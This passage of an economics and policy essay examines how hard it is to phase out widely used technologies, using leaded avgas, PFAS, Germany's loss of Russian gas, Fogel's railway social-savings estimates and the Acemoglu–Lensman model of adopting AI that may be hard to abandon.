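In July 2026, the FAA published a plan to phase out leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, or by the end of 2032 in Alaska. The agency will first test and compare unleaded fuels, then give airports and pilots time to try them before a national changeover. The plan leaves open which fuels will be available, what the change will cost owners, and whether the fuels can be mixed. The FAA intends to publish a fuller version once the first phase ends in late 2027. One of its fuel specialists estimates that building a distribution network will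 take another 18 to 24 months, which would use up most of the time left before the deadline. The agency's deputy administrator called the schedule aggressive (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*).

The fleet's age makes it harder to convert. Active single-engine piston aircraft average about 50 years old, and some of their manufacturers no longer exist. Federal investigators are still asking pilots in Alaska about fuel supplies, operating costs and logistics (Ryan, 2026, *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots’ Input on Unleaded Avgas*).

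American law also protects the supply of leaded fuel. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to stop airports from restricting sales of 100LL until a suitable replacement is available or the deadline arrives. Santa Clara County in California had ended sales at its two airports in 2022, after a study found raised lead levels in the blood of children living near one of them. The FAA ruled that ending sales broke the conditions of the airports' federal grants, and the county appealed. In August 2026, neither airport was selling 100LL.

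Inhaler makers had to justify their need for CFCs every year, whereas pilots can keep using leaded fuel without applying. This may help explain why inhalers changed faster, although the two technical problems are not equally hard. The greater pressure on aviation may come from its supplier. Only one company sells the lead additive in the American market, and it has indicated that it will eventually stop. The FAA warns that buying the additive elsewhere could mean relying on sources such as China.

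### PFAS

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) present regulators with far more decisions than CFCs did, because CFC exemptions mostly concerned one product. These synthetic chemicals have very strong bonds between carbon and fluorine, so they break down extremely slowly. They also repel water and grease and withstand heat, and manufacturers put them in many products, including raincoats, frying pans, medical devices, seals and semiconductors. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400.

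In 2019, the environmental chemist Ian Cousins and colleagues adapted the Montreal test to PFAS by sorting uses into three categories:

- **Non-essential:** uses that are convenient or profitable but that society could do without, such as ski wax.
- **Substitutable:** uses that perform an important function for which adequate alternatives exist, such as most firefighting foams.
- **Essential:** uses that are necessary for health, safety or another important purpose and have no established alternative, such as some medical devices.

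Under this scheme, regulators could ban ski wax immediately, without waiting for a replacement. They would allow essential uses for now but expect companies to keep looking for alternatives.

The European Commission adopted a similar approach for the most harmful chemicals in April 2024, with criteria that follow the first two conditions of the Montreal test. Its examples of functions critical to society include energy supply and scientific research. An alternative does not have to match the chemical's performance, as long as it delivers a level of service that society can accept. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a harmful coating only because it works slightly better than the next best one.

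The criteria are guidance, and EU chemicals law does not yet apply them automatically. The PFAS restriction now in preparation relies on an older test of whether the costs of banning each use are proportionate to the benefits. The EU already restricts some PFAS, but many remain unregulated, and in July 2021 five national authorities began the process for a ban on the whole group. Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then assessed the proposal. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains that the committee on risk favoured a full ban on scientific grounds, while the committee on social and economic effects preferred a ban with exemptions for particular uses.

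The second committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reported that EU legislation was expected in early 2027. The Commission still has to draft it, and member states, the European Parliament and the Council will then be involved. The scope of the ban and its exemptions remains unsettled until the legislation is final.

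Five and a half years was not long enough to examine every use closely. In June 2026, ECHA (2026) listed eight sectors that the committees had taken into account but had not evaluated in detail, including printing, seals, machinery, explosives, military equipment and some medical uses. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) notes that the economic committee had too little information on the unassessed sectors to judge whether a ban or an exemption would be proportionate. These uses are important. For example, a chemical plant can leak or stop without its seals, even though they may be a small part of it.

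### How many uses would qualify

Case-by-case review suited CFCs because the exemptions covered only a small share of use. The world used roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, so the 13,870 tonnes authorised for 1996 were just over 1 percent of that. In 2010, eleven countries held exemptions, almost all for inhalers. Leaded aviation fuel is a similarly small remnant, at 180 million gallons a year, less than 0.2 percent of the petrol Americans bought each year in the mid-1980s.

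With a general-purpose technology, the proportions could be reversed. Suppose a government banned electricity but offered exemptions under the four conditions of Decision IV/25, and its officials identified 5,000 separate uses. If each review took one person a week, a hundred reviewers could finish in about a year, which is a large task but smaller than others that governments manage.

The results would be a bigger problem than the workload. Pumping drinking water and lighting an operating theatre would pass easily, and a cinema might pass too, because the test includes culture. Most such uses have no feasible alternative. If 80 percent of the 5,000 passed, the government would have to grant 4,000 exemptions to end 1,000 uses, probably those that people would miss least. The 80 percent is illustrative, but any figure near it would turn the ban into a licensing system for a technology that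 remained in general use.

The exempted uses would also keep the supply system in place. A hospital needs power stations, transmission lines and people to maintain them, and once these exist, supplying the cinema next door costs relatively little. The same thing happened on a small scale when a factory stayed open for users of CFC inhalers, and when airports kept leaded aviation fuel because it suited their most demanding customers.

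Defenders of the essential-use approach can reply that regulators need not examine every use separately, because they can exempt a broad category and remove particular uses from it later. The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a general exemption for laboratories, so they did not have to judge each laboratory's work. They later removed some uses from it, including tests for oil in water and for tar in road-paving materials. Regulators can also use Cousins and colleagues' non-essential category to ban a short list of uses and leave the rest alone.

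Expiry dates reduce the load further by making users prove that they still need an exemption. The 2023 proposal for the PFAS ban would have given many uses five or twelve more years after an eighteen-month transition period. Environmental groups want the final law to be stricter. EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026), from a European network of such groups, calls for few exemptions, all with strict time limits.

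Both methods would make the paperwork manageable, but neither would do much to lower the share of uses that qualify. A broad exemption for health care would avoid thousands of reviews of hospital equipment but would leave hospitals as dependent on electricity as before. An expiry date gives companies a reason to look for a substitute, but they may not find one. Europe's target for CFC inhalers slipped by about six years even though some substitutes were already on the market. If a use still had no substitute by the deadline, the government would have to extend the exemption or let people lose the service.

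## Breadth of use and the cost of losing an input

A count of exempted uses shows how many activities need a technology, but not how much people would lose without it. To estimate that loss, economists usually start with how much buyers spend on the technology. In 1978, Charles Hulten proved that when a small shock hits one industry in a competitive economy, the percentage loss of total output equals the size of the shock multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). If oil sales are 2 percent of GDP, and oil producers get 1 percent less oil from the same workers and wells, total output falls by 0.02 percent.

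Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that in a competitive market, all buyers value one more barrel of oil at the same price, so the price measures what the economy loses when a barrel goes missing. That loss doesn't depend on how many industries use oil or how hard it is to replace.

Baqaee and his co-authors found that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs rose by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of suppliers they lost. Under perfect competition, their costs would not have changed, because they could have bought from other suppliers at the same price. Sales can therefore understate what buyers lose even when the shock is small. The theorem is even less reliable for large shocks.

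### Electricity and Walmart

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. By Hulten's rule, losing half of either would reduce GDP by 2 percent. But if a Walmart closed, its shoppers could go to another shop, whereas a power cut can stop a factory, a bank and a water pump at once.

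The rule fails here because the price of electricity reflects only the least valuable use that someone will still pay for. A hospital would pay far more than the going rate to keep its ventilators running, but it does not have to while other people are using electricity to light empty car parks. A small shortage turns off only the car park lights, but a large one also stops the ventilators, whose value the old price does not measure.

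Baqaee and Farhi modeled the American economy using data on dozens of industries. Oil and gas had about the same sales share as retail trade, so small shocks to either did similar damage to the economy. A large fall in productivity did much more damage in oil and gas than in retail trade, and more than in any other industry, including bigger ones.

Breadth of use is one reason some inputs are harder to do without than others. People can respond to an energy shortage by buying products that don't need energy, as long as such products exist. If every product needs energy, the only way left to adjust is for producers to change how they make things.

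The elasticity of substitution measures how easily users can replace one input with others. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent rise in an input's relative price leads users to cut their use of it by about 5 percent relative to other inputs. At an elasticity of zero, they cannot use less of it without producing less.

Suppose energy sales are 4 percent of output in two economies. In the first, every industry uses energy with the same intensity. In the second, only one industry in ten uses it, but ten times as intensively. Producers in both find energy hard to replace (an elasticity of 0.1), while shoppers switch readily between products (an elasticity of 2). By Baqaee and Farhi's formula, the extra loss beyond Hulten's rule is about five times as large in the first economy. This difference can't be seen from energy sales alone, since they are the same in both.

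Losses are smaller if workers can move into producing more of the scarce input. Baqaee and Farhi find that free movement of labour removes much of the extra damage, but they consider such movement unrealistic in the short run.

### How scarcity raises an input's share

When the supply of a hard-to-replace input falls, its price rises by a larger percentage, so buyers spend more on less of it. Crude oil cost about $3.50 a barrel in 1972, $11 in 1974 and $31 after OPEC, the exporters' cartel, restricted supply again in 1979. Spending on oil rose from about 2 percent of world output in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980. As Baqaee notes, losing a given percentage of the oil supply would therefore have done about four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

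For a large shock, Baqaee and Farhi replace the starting share in Hulten's rule with the average of the shares before and after. They estimate that world oil production fell 13 percent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. The estimated loss is 0.23 percent of world output using oil's 1972 share of 1.8 percent, and 0.61 percent using the average of that share and the 1979 share of 7.6 percent. The 13 percent figure is debatable because nobody knows how fast production would otherwise have grown, but averaging the shares nearly triples the estimated loss whatever the size of the shock. Both estimates leave out knock-on effects such as lower investment, so the full loss was probably higher.

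This method works well after the event, when statisticians have recorded how far the share rose. A forecaster has to predict the rise, which means guessing how easily users will find substitutes.

### A worked example

Economists often make that guess with a formula that assumes a constant elasticity of substitution. Let s be the input's original share of spending, q the fraction of the input that remains, and σ the elasticity. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output as a fraction of its original level is:

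Y = (s × q^r + 1 − s)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, apply the formula to an input with a 1 percent share that loses a fifth of its supply. At an elasticity of 0.05, r is −19. Raising 0.8 to the power of −19 gives about 69.4. Multiplying that by 0.01 and adding 0.99 gives 1.684. Raising this to the power of −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7 percent.

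The loss would be 0.2 percent under Hulten's rule. It would be 20 percent at an elasticity of zero, because workers and machines would need the input in fixed proportions, so a fifth of them would be idle. The table shows the same calculation for inputs with larger shares.

| Input's share of spending | Loss by Hulten's rule | Loss at an elasticity of 0.05 | Loss at an elasticity of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
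| 1% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 4% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 6.0% | 14.9% | 20% |

Moll and colleagues emphasise how much a little flexibility helps. For the input with a 1 percent share, raising the elasticity from zero to 0.05 removes more than six-sevenths of the damage. Flexibility helps less as the share grows, and with a share of 30 percent the same increase removes only about a quarter of the damage.

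### From a partial cut to complete removal

The size of the cut matters even for an input with a small share. In the next table, the share stays at 1 percent and the cut varies.

| Cut in the input | Loss at an elasticity of 0.05 | Loss at an elasticity of 0.5 | Loss at an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 36% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 87% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 1.8% |
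| 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.0% |

The 20 percent cut lowers output by about 0.2 percent whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2, so someone who observed only that cut could not tell the two elasticities apart. Removing the input completely reduces output by 2 percent if the elasticity is 2 and to zero if it is 0.5.

If an input's elasticity of substitution is above one, other inputs can replace it entirely, at some cost. If the elasticity is one or below, output falls to zero without the input. Refiners could replace lead in petrol entirely, so its elasticity was well above one, and the deep cut of the 1980s was a fair guide to the effects of the ban that followed. A partial cut in electricity use would not be a fair guide to the effects of losing electricity altogether.

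The zero is unrealistic. People grew food and built cities before they had electricity, and the formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however scarce the input becomes. Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian gas embargo*, shows that the formula can give strange results. If an economist treated the gas in one part of Germany as a separate input, losing all of it would, in the formula, reduce the whole country's output to zero. The result depends on how broadly the economist defines the input. A broad definition is easier to defend, because one region can often get gas from another, while little else can do what electricity does.

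As a cut deepens, the elasticity could rise if engineers have enough years to find new methods, or it could fall because users tend to make the easiest replacements first. The first fifth of a cut gives little evidence of which would happen.

### Germany's loss of Russian gas

Germany provided a real-world test in 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany got about 55 percent of its gas from Russia by the usual estimate, although its Council of Economic Experts put the 2021 figure at 40 percent. It had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by ship. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?"

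Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2024), in *What if?*, reproduce a forecast they first published less than two weeks after the invasion. They assumed that households and firms would have 30 percent less gas. Gas made up about 1 percent of national spending, and published studies put its short-run elasticity at about 0.18. To be cautious, they used 0.1, which gave a loss of 2.3 percent of national spending. They rounded this up to 3 percent to allow for effects the model left out. A larger model with 30 industries and some 40 countries gave 0.2 to 0.3 percent, so the published range was 0.5 to 3 percent of GDP. Moll and colleagues, two of whom worked on the forecast, later reported the range as 1 to 3 percent.

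Other forecasts of the loss were much higher. The consultancy Prognos expected about 12 percent. Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, estimated 5.2 to 12 percent in his main scenario, and the German central bank estimated 5.1 percent.

The German government decided not to impose an embargo, but Russia reduced deliveries in June and stopped the flow through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compare July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in 2019 to 2021. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its earlier consumption. Other suppliers, chiefly Norway and exporters of liquefied gas, provided extra gas equal to 34 percent of that consumption. Consumption had to fall because the extra gas didn't cover the loss and Germany also put more gas into storage.

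| Users | Fall in gas use |
|---|---|
| Industry | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 17% |
| Power stations | 2% |
| All users | 20% |

Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13 percent of the savings in 2022 to mild weather. Power stations saved almost nothing because drought had reduced hydropower and many French nuclear reactors were out of service, which left Europe short of electricity from other sources.

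Germany had a mild recession, with GDP falling by 0.4 percent in the last quarter of 2022 and by 0.1 percent in the next. A better measure of the cost is the gap between actual and forecast output. Bachmann and colleagues find that output over the year from July 2022 was 1.9 percent below the joint forecast Germany's main economic institutes made that spring, and that the gap later grew to 3 percent. They consider this an upper limit on the cost of the cut-off, because other events may have contributed. But the institutes made their forecast after the invasion, when energy was already expensive, so the gap may miss part of the cost of the wider energy crisis.

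### Why the forecasts differed

Krebs assumed that a gas embargo in spring 2022 would leave Germany short of 290 terawatt-hours, or 32 percent of its annual use. Power stations and buildings could save 160 terawatt-hours, so industry would have to cut its consumption by 53 percent. Six gas-intensive industries, including chemicals, metals and glass, could not replace gas quickly, and their lost production would reduce GDP by 1.6 percent. Their customers relied on specialised materials, so Krebs multiplied this loss by between two and five to allow for stoppages further along the supply chain, which raised it to between 3.2 and 8 percent of GDP. He then added 2 to 4 percent for weaker spending.

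Much of the difference between his estimate and the outcome comes from the size of the shortage, since industry cut its gas use by 26 percent rather than the 53 percent he had assumed. In another scenario, Krebs assumed that imports would be easier to replace and that industry would have to save 33 percent. He then estimated a loss from disrupted production of 1.2 to 3 percent, almost the same as Bachmann and colleagues' range, or 3.2 to 7 percent once he included weaker spending. Quoting only his 12 percent therefore overstates his disagreement with them. By July 2022, when he published the revised paper, he also thought a severe shortage had become less likely.

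Moll and colleagues reply that even an embargo in April would not have caused a severe shortage. Germany took in about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, and ended the winter with 160 terawatt-hours in storage. If consumption and other imports had stayed the same, its stores would have been about 25 percent full without the Russian gas, instead of 65 percent. They concede that an earlier stop would probably have raised prices further and cost more.

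The evidence on supply chains is stronger. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close to 20 percent, but other industries' output declined only slightly. Many customers could buy the missing materials abroad. BASF made less ammonia, which requires a lot of gas, at its main German site and brought it in from elsewhere, including its own plant in the United States. By July 2022 the company was telling investors that the German site could run on half its normal gas. Like Ethyl Corporation when it called lead essential, BASF had a commercial reason to overstate its dependence.

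Geerolf criticizes the formula more than the forecast. For a 30 percent cut in gas, the formula gives a loss of 2.3 percent of output at an elasticity of 0.1, but 11.3 percent at 0.05 and 15.3 percent at 0.04. The result therefore depends on small differences in the elasticity, which economists can measure only roughly. A quarter of the gas estimates in the studies behind the average of 0.18 were 0.05 or lower.

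He also finds the implied prices implausible. At an elasticity of 0.1, users would cut their gas use by 30 percent only if its relative price rose 35-fold, yet the formula gives a fall in output of just 2.3 percent. He argues that many firms would shut down at such prices and so stop using labour and machines as well as gas. He expects the elasticity to fall as gas runs short, because a chemical company can find another source of heat but cannot easily replace gas as a raw material.

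Bachmann and colleagues defend their choice of elasticity by arguing that, with values below about 0.04, the price of energy and its share of spending would rise to absurd levels. They also argue that an economy can be more flexible than a single factory. A glassworks may be unable to change its furnace overnight, for example, but its customers can buy glass from another country.

Spending on gas during the crisis supports their view of the elasticity. If the elasticity had been 0.05, a 20 percent cut in gas would have raised its share of national spending from 1 percent to about 41 percent. Moll and colleagues report that the share peaked at around 4 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.14 by the same formula. This is only a rough check, because many households were still paying older contract prices and because it relies on the formula that Geerolf distrusts.

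At an elasticity of 0.14, the formula gives a loss of only about 0.5 percent of output from the 20 percent cut, well below the gap between the institutes' forecast and what happened. Weaker spending may account for some of the difference. When energy bills rise, households buy less of other things, and firms lay off workers, who then spend less too. Moll and colleagues say leaving out this effect was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis. Two later studies that included it estimated maximum losses of just under 3 percent and 3.4 percent.

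Both sides had some stake in the answer. A trade union federation paid for Krebs's study, the federation's research foundation published Geerolf's paper, and Moll and colleagues were judging a forecast that two of them had helped write. Still, the outcome was much closer to the forecast of at most 3 percent than to the forecast of 12 percent.

### What Germany kept

Germany replaced a gas supplier and cut its gas use, but it did not give up gas. During the nine months that Moll and colleagues studied, it still burned about four-fifths of the usual amount. It kept its gas pipelines, boilers and furnaces, and most of the new supply arrived through the existing European network.

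Germany could also import goods made with other countries' gas. Brudermüller's company, for example, could bring in ammonia from America because the plant there still had cheap gas. That option would disappear if every country gave up gas together. This applies even more to fossil fuels as a whole, which still supply most of the world's energy.

Even with the relatively encouraging elasticity of 0.14 and the same 1 percent share, the formula implies that a 90 percent cut in gas would reduce output by nearly 80 percent. That figure is far outside anything Germany experienced and deserves little trust, but there is also little reason to assume that Germans could have given up the remaining four-fifths of their gas as easily as the first fifth.

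## The performance gap between a technology and its alternatives

Economic historians use a method called social savings that identifies what would replace an input, which the elasticity of substitution doesn't do. They estimate how much more it would have cost to do everything people did with a technology in a given year using the next-best method. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, gives the formula as the old price minus the new price, multiplied by the quantity people use after the innovation. If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million.

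Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, developed the method to test the belief that railways had been indispensable to the growth of the United States. He argued that the railways' success against the canals proved little, because a small difference in price can move nearly all the traffic. If a Chicago merchant made nine cents on each bushel of wheat and the railway saved him two cents, his profit would rise by 22 percent and he would switch. But if all the wheat shipped between regions had switched for the same two-cent saving, the country would have saved only $3.3 million a year.

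### Fogel's estimate for 1890

In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962), Fogel started with the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South, which came to about 15.7 million tons in 1890. Freight rates were lower by water than by rail. Moving a ton of wheat one mile between Chicago and New York cost 0.139 cents by boat and 0.523 cents by train. Water routes were longer, averaging 1,574 miles against 926 by rail, but the freight bill would still have been $38 million lower without railways. Fogel then estimated the cost of the disadvantages of boats that freight rates didn't include.

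| Item | Extra cost without railways |
|---|---|
| Freight charges | −$38 million |
| Cargo lost or damaged | $6 million |
| Moving cargo between vessels | $16 million |
| Larger stocks of food | $48 million |
| Wagons to cities away from water | $20 million |
| Public spending on waterways | $18 million |
| Total | $70 million |

The largest item is the cost of delays. Water routes closed for about five months a year, and Fogel allowed another month for slower journeys. Eastern merchants could have covered both delays by holding six months' extra supply, worth $297 million. Interest on that stock would have cost $18 million a year and storage $30 million.

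The total was about 0.6 percent of the country's $12 billion gross national product (GNP), although Fogel rounds it up to about 1 percent. It was this small only because the country had rivers, lakes and canals. Wagons cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, and Fogel estimated that relying on them alone would have cost some $4 billion more, over a third of GNP.

Fogel's 1964 book added local trade between farms and the main Midwestern markets to his estimate of the loss without railroads. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, summarise his estimate as $73 million for long-distance trade and $248 million for local trade, or 2.7 percent of GNP together. Most of the local figure was the rent on farmland more than 40 miles from a waterway, which Fogel assumed farmers would have abandoned. He thought new canals and better roads could have made up part of the loss.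 In a review of the book, Lance Davis reports that these improvements would have cut the local figure from 2.1 percent of GNP to about 1 percent.

Fogel extended his estimate to all freight, though not to passengers, and got an upper limit of 4.7 percent of GNP. He had calculated that losing 1 percent would set the economy back about three months, so losing 4.7 percent would delay it by a little over a year.

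### What the estimate leaves out

Fogel's method assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. They would have shipped less, so the method overstates the loss, and the error grows with the price gap. Leunig calculates the error for a case in which a 10 percent rise in price cuts purchases by about 10 percent. The true loss is 69 percent of the social saving if the old technology costs twice as much as the new one, but only 26 percent if it costs ten times as much.

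The correction lowers Fogel's figure for American farm freight by a modest 28 percent, but it matters much more for passengers. Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, put the social saving from British passenger railways at 14 percent of national income in 1912, but the benefit to travellers at only 6 percent. Cheap trains let the masses travel, and many of those journeys would never have been made by coach or on foot.

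Fogel also counted only the cost of transport, leaving out businesses that grew because transport was cheap. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1969 that if such businesses became more efficient as they grew, the full benefit might be ten times Fogel's figure. He gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue had 786 pages and perhaps 40,000 products. Canals could not have delivered these products quickly and reliably all year.

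Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, estimate part of this missing benefit. Census records show that American manufacturers typically spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. Expanding a factory therefore added more value than it cost, but obstacles such as scarce credit kept many factories small. Railways gave them more customers and encouraged them to grow. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railways, in addition to the 2.7 percent loss Fogel estimated for transport.

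The total loss from removing railways in the United States would have been about 8 percent with the population unchanged. If the population had been smaller without railways, the productivity loss alone would have been 27 percent. The 27 percent figure holds each worker's standard of living constant, so it reflects a smaller population rather than poorer workers. Even the 8 percent figure undermines Fogel's claim that a social saving is an upper limit.

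Peter McClelland objected in 1968 that Fogel assumed boats could carry far more freight at the same cost per ton. The Erie Canal carried 3.2 million tons in 1890 and could have carried 10 million, but without railways it might have needed to carry about 13 million. Fogel replied in *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (1979) that even 5,000 miles of additional parallel canals would have raised the social saving by only 0.1 percent of GNP.

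Fogel's reply addresses crowding on the main routes better than access to them. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that his proposed canals would have offset only 13 percent of the agricultural loss from removing the railways, because railways ran close to so many more farms. They also find that if boat owners had then raised their rates, the loss would have been 22 percent larger.

### Why the gap widens

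Fogel could treat boats as a serious alternative because many were still running. Of the 43 most important destination cities in his study, 32 were on waterways in use in 1890. Another seven were on waterways that had fallen out of use because of competition from railways, and reopening them would have taken time and money.

The rivals of any successful general-purpose technology tend to lose the income they could have spent on improvements. Between 1850 and 1890, American railway companies bought stronger locomotives and joined separate lines into a network, while canal owners lost the traffic that might have paid for improvements. Estimates of the social saving from railways in other places also rise over time. Leunig's survey gives a saving of 7.5 percent of national income for Spain in 1878 and 11 percent in 1912, though part of that increase came from heavier traffic rather than a wider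 gap on each journey.

Users widen the gap further when they redesign their work around the technology. New York and London had power stations by 1881, but Slate's *The Shock of the New* (2007), drawing on David's research, notes that an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Steam-powered factories had several floors built around the engine, and many owners who bought an electric motor first used it to turn the old shafts. Later they installed a separate motor for each group of machines, and eventually for each machine.

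In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) dates manufacturing's shift to electric motors to between 1880 and 1930. The motors reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but he finds the more important benefit was greater output from the same labour and capital. The largest gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

In 1900, a factory owner with one motor turning the old shafts could have gone back to steam by reconnecting an engine. By 1930, an owner with a motor on every machine would have needed new shafts and probably a different building. Suppose, for illustration, that power makes up 3 percent of a factory's costs and that steam power costs 50 percent more than electricity. A social-savings calculation based on the price of power would put the loss from going back at 1.5 percent of costs. But if the electric layout also lets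 the same workers and machines make 20 percent more goods, losing it raises the cost of each item by a further 20 percent, so the calculation would miss nearly all of the loss.

In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used the history of electric power to explain why rapid progress in computing had at first produced disappointing gains in productivity. If he was right, early estimates of the performance gap between a general-purpose technology and its alternatives will be too low, because users have not yet reorganised around the technology.

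### How a gap can close

A gap closes when the alternative improves faster than the technology people already use, as solar power has done. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024. By then it was 41 percent cheaper than electricity from the cheapest new fossil-fuel plants. Early buyers, many of them subsidized, paid high prices while manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply.

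Solar plants also need storage or other backup at night. The same agency found that the cost of installed batteries fell by 93 percent over those years, to $192 per kilowatt-hour of capacity. Prices have continued to fall. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack, without the rest of the installation, at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025.

Storage adds less to the cost of each kilowatt-hour the more often the battery is used. At $192 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, a battery paid off over 15 years at 7 percent interest costs about $21 a year. With daily use, that adds roughly 6 cents to each kilowatt-hour, so solar power after dark costs about 10 cents. At the 2010 price, storage alone would have added more than 70 cents. But a battery used only on ten dark, windless days a year still adds about $2.10 per kilowatt-hour. The gap with fossil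 fuels has therefore closed in sunny hours and narrowed greatly in the evenings, but long spells of bad weather remain expensive to cover.

Closing this gap makes it possible to replace coal-fired power stations without giving up electricity. A hospital can run the same ventilators on solar power without retraining its staff. However, cheap solar power does not help the hospital manage without electricity, and probably makes that harder, because people find more uses for electricity when it is cheaper.

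### Substitutes for electricity and computing

Each substitute for electricity covers only some of its uses. Steam engines and compressed air can drive machines, gas can light rooms, and burning fuel can heat them, but none of these can run a telephone network or a scanner. Many of the substitutes also now depend on electricity. A modern gas boiler has an electric pump and controls, and a factory making steam engines would probably use electric machine tools. Using today's price of a gas boiler in a social-savings estimate would mean assuming that its maker still had electricity.

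Without computers, the next-best method for many office tasks is a clerk with paper files and a mechanical calculator. If a clerk needs ten seconds for one multiplication, a billion multiplications would take nearly 1,400 years of full-time work. An ordinary phone can do them in about a second. Most of the people who once did such work efficiently have also retired.

The social savings method gives absurd results with a gap this large. If a country spends 3 percent of its national income on computing and the alternative costs a million times as much, the social saving is 30,000 times national income, far more than the country could lose. People would do without most of the calculations instead. Leunig's formula can allow for this, but the result depends almost entirely on how strongly demand responds to price.

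| Fall in use for each 1 percent rise in price | Estimated loss from a million-fold price rise |
|---|---|
| 1.5 percent | 6 percent of national income |
| 1 percent | 41 percent of national income |
| 0.5 percent | 60 times national income |

The method works well for comparing one way of supplying electricity or computing with another, where the gap is small and the substitute is already on sale. It is of little use for estimating what people would lose without electricity or computing altogether because, as with Germany's gas, responses to small changes give little evidence about such large ones.

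### Adopting a technology that may be hard to leave

People who expect the gap to widen have a reason to be careful about adopting the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this choice with generative AI in mind. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, each sector using the new technology may be unable to switch back, in which case the damage there continues indefinitely. For example, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after discovering that the models harm learning.

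Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will happen, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A planner who cares about total output, net of damage, should move a sector to the new technology when:

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × cost of being stuck

The loss from being stuck with a new technology is the future output the old one would have provided, plus the damage the new one causes, minus what the new one produces.

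In the numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. The initial chance that a disaster lies ahead is 20 percent, and if there is one, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, a sector using the new technology has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with that technology. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times what the sector produces. With these numbers, the formula gives the following best path as long as no disaster occurs.

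| Years from the start | Sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using a technology that improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption should start slowly and speed up once society is fairly confident that the technology is safe. The sectors that would suffer least from a disaster should adopt it first. A faster-improving technology should take longer to spread through the whole economy, partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's power, and partly because fast growth puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. In a version of the model where damage stays fixed, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

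The delay also depends on how hard it is to switch back. With the slower of the two new technologies, full adoption takes about 53 years if no sector could switch back, 43 years if half could not, and 22 years if one in ten could not. If every sector could always switch back, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperforms the old one. A disaster would then do harm only until people switched back, which the model assumes they can do at once.

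Private firms would adopt the new technology too early because they ignore some of the harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use or temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most damage.

The model omits much of what makes real technologies hard to abandon. It assumes a sector is as likely to be stuck after one year of use as after forty, whereas the owner of an electric factory would have found it much harder to return to steam in 1930 than in 1900. The model's old technology also keeps improving by 2 percent a year even if nobody uses it, while America's canals fell idle as soon as they lost their traffic. If the old technology decayed instead, even sectors that managed to switch back would lose output, so early adoption would be riskier than the model implies. A government might then have reason to pay to keep the old method in working order, a cost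 that Acemoglu and Lensman do not consider.

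## Why fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy

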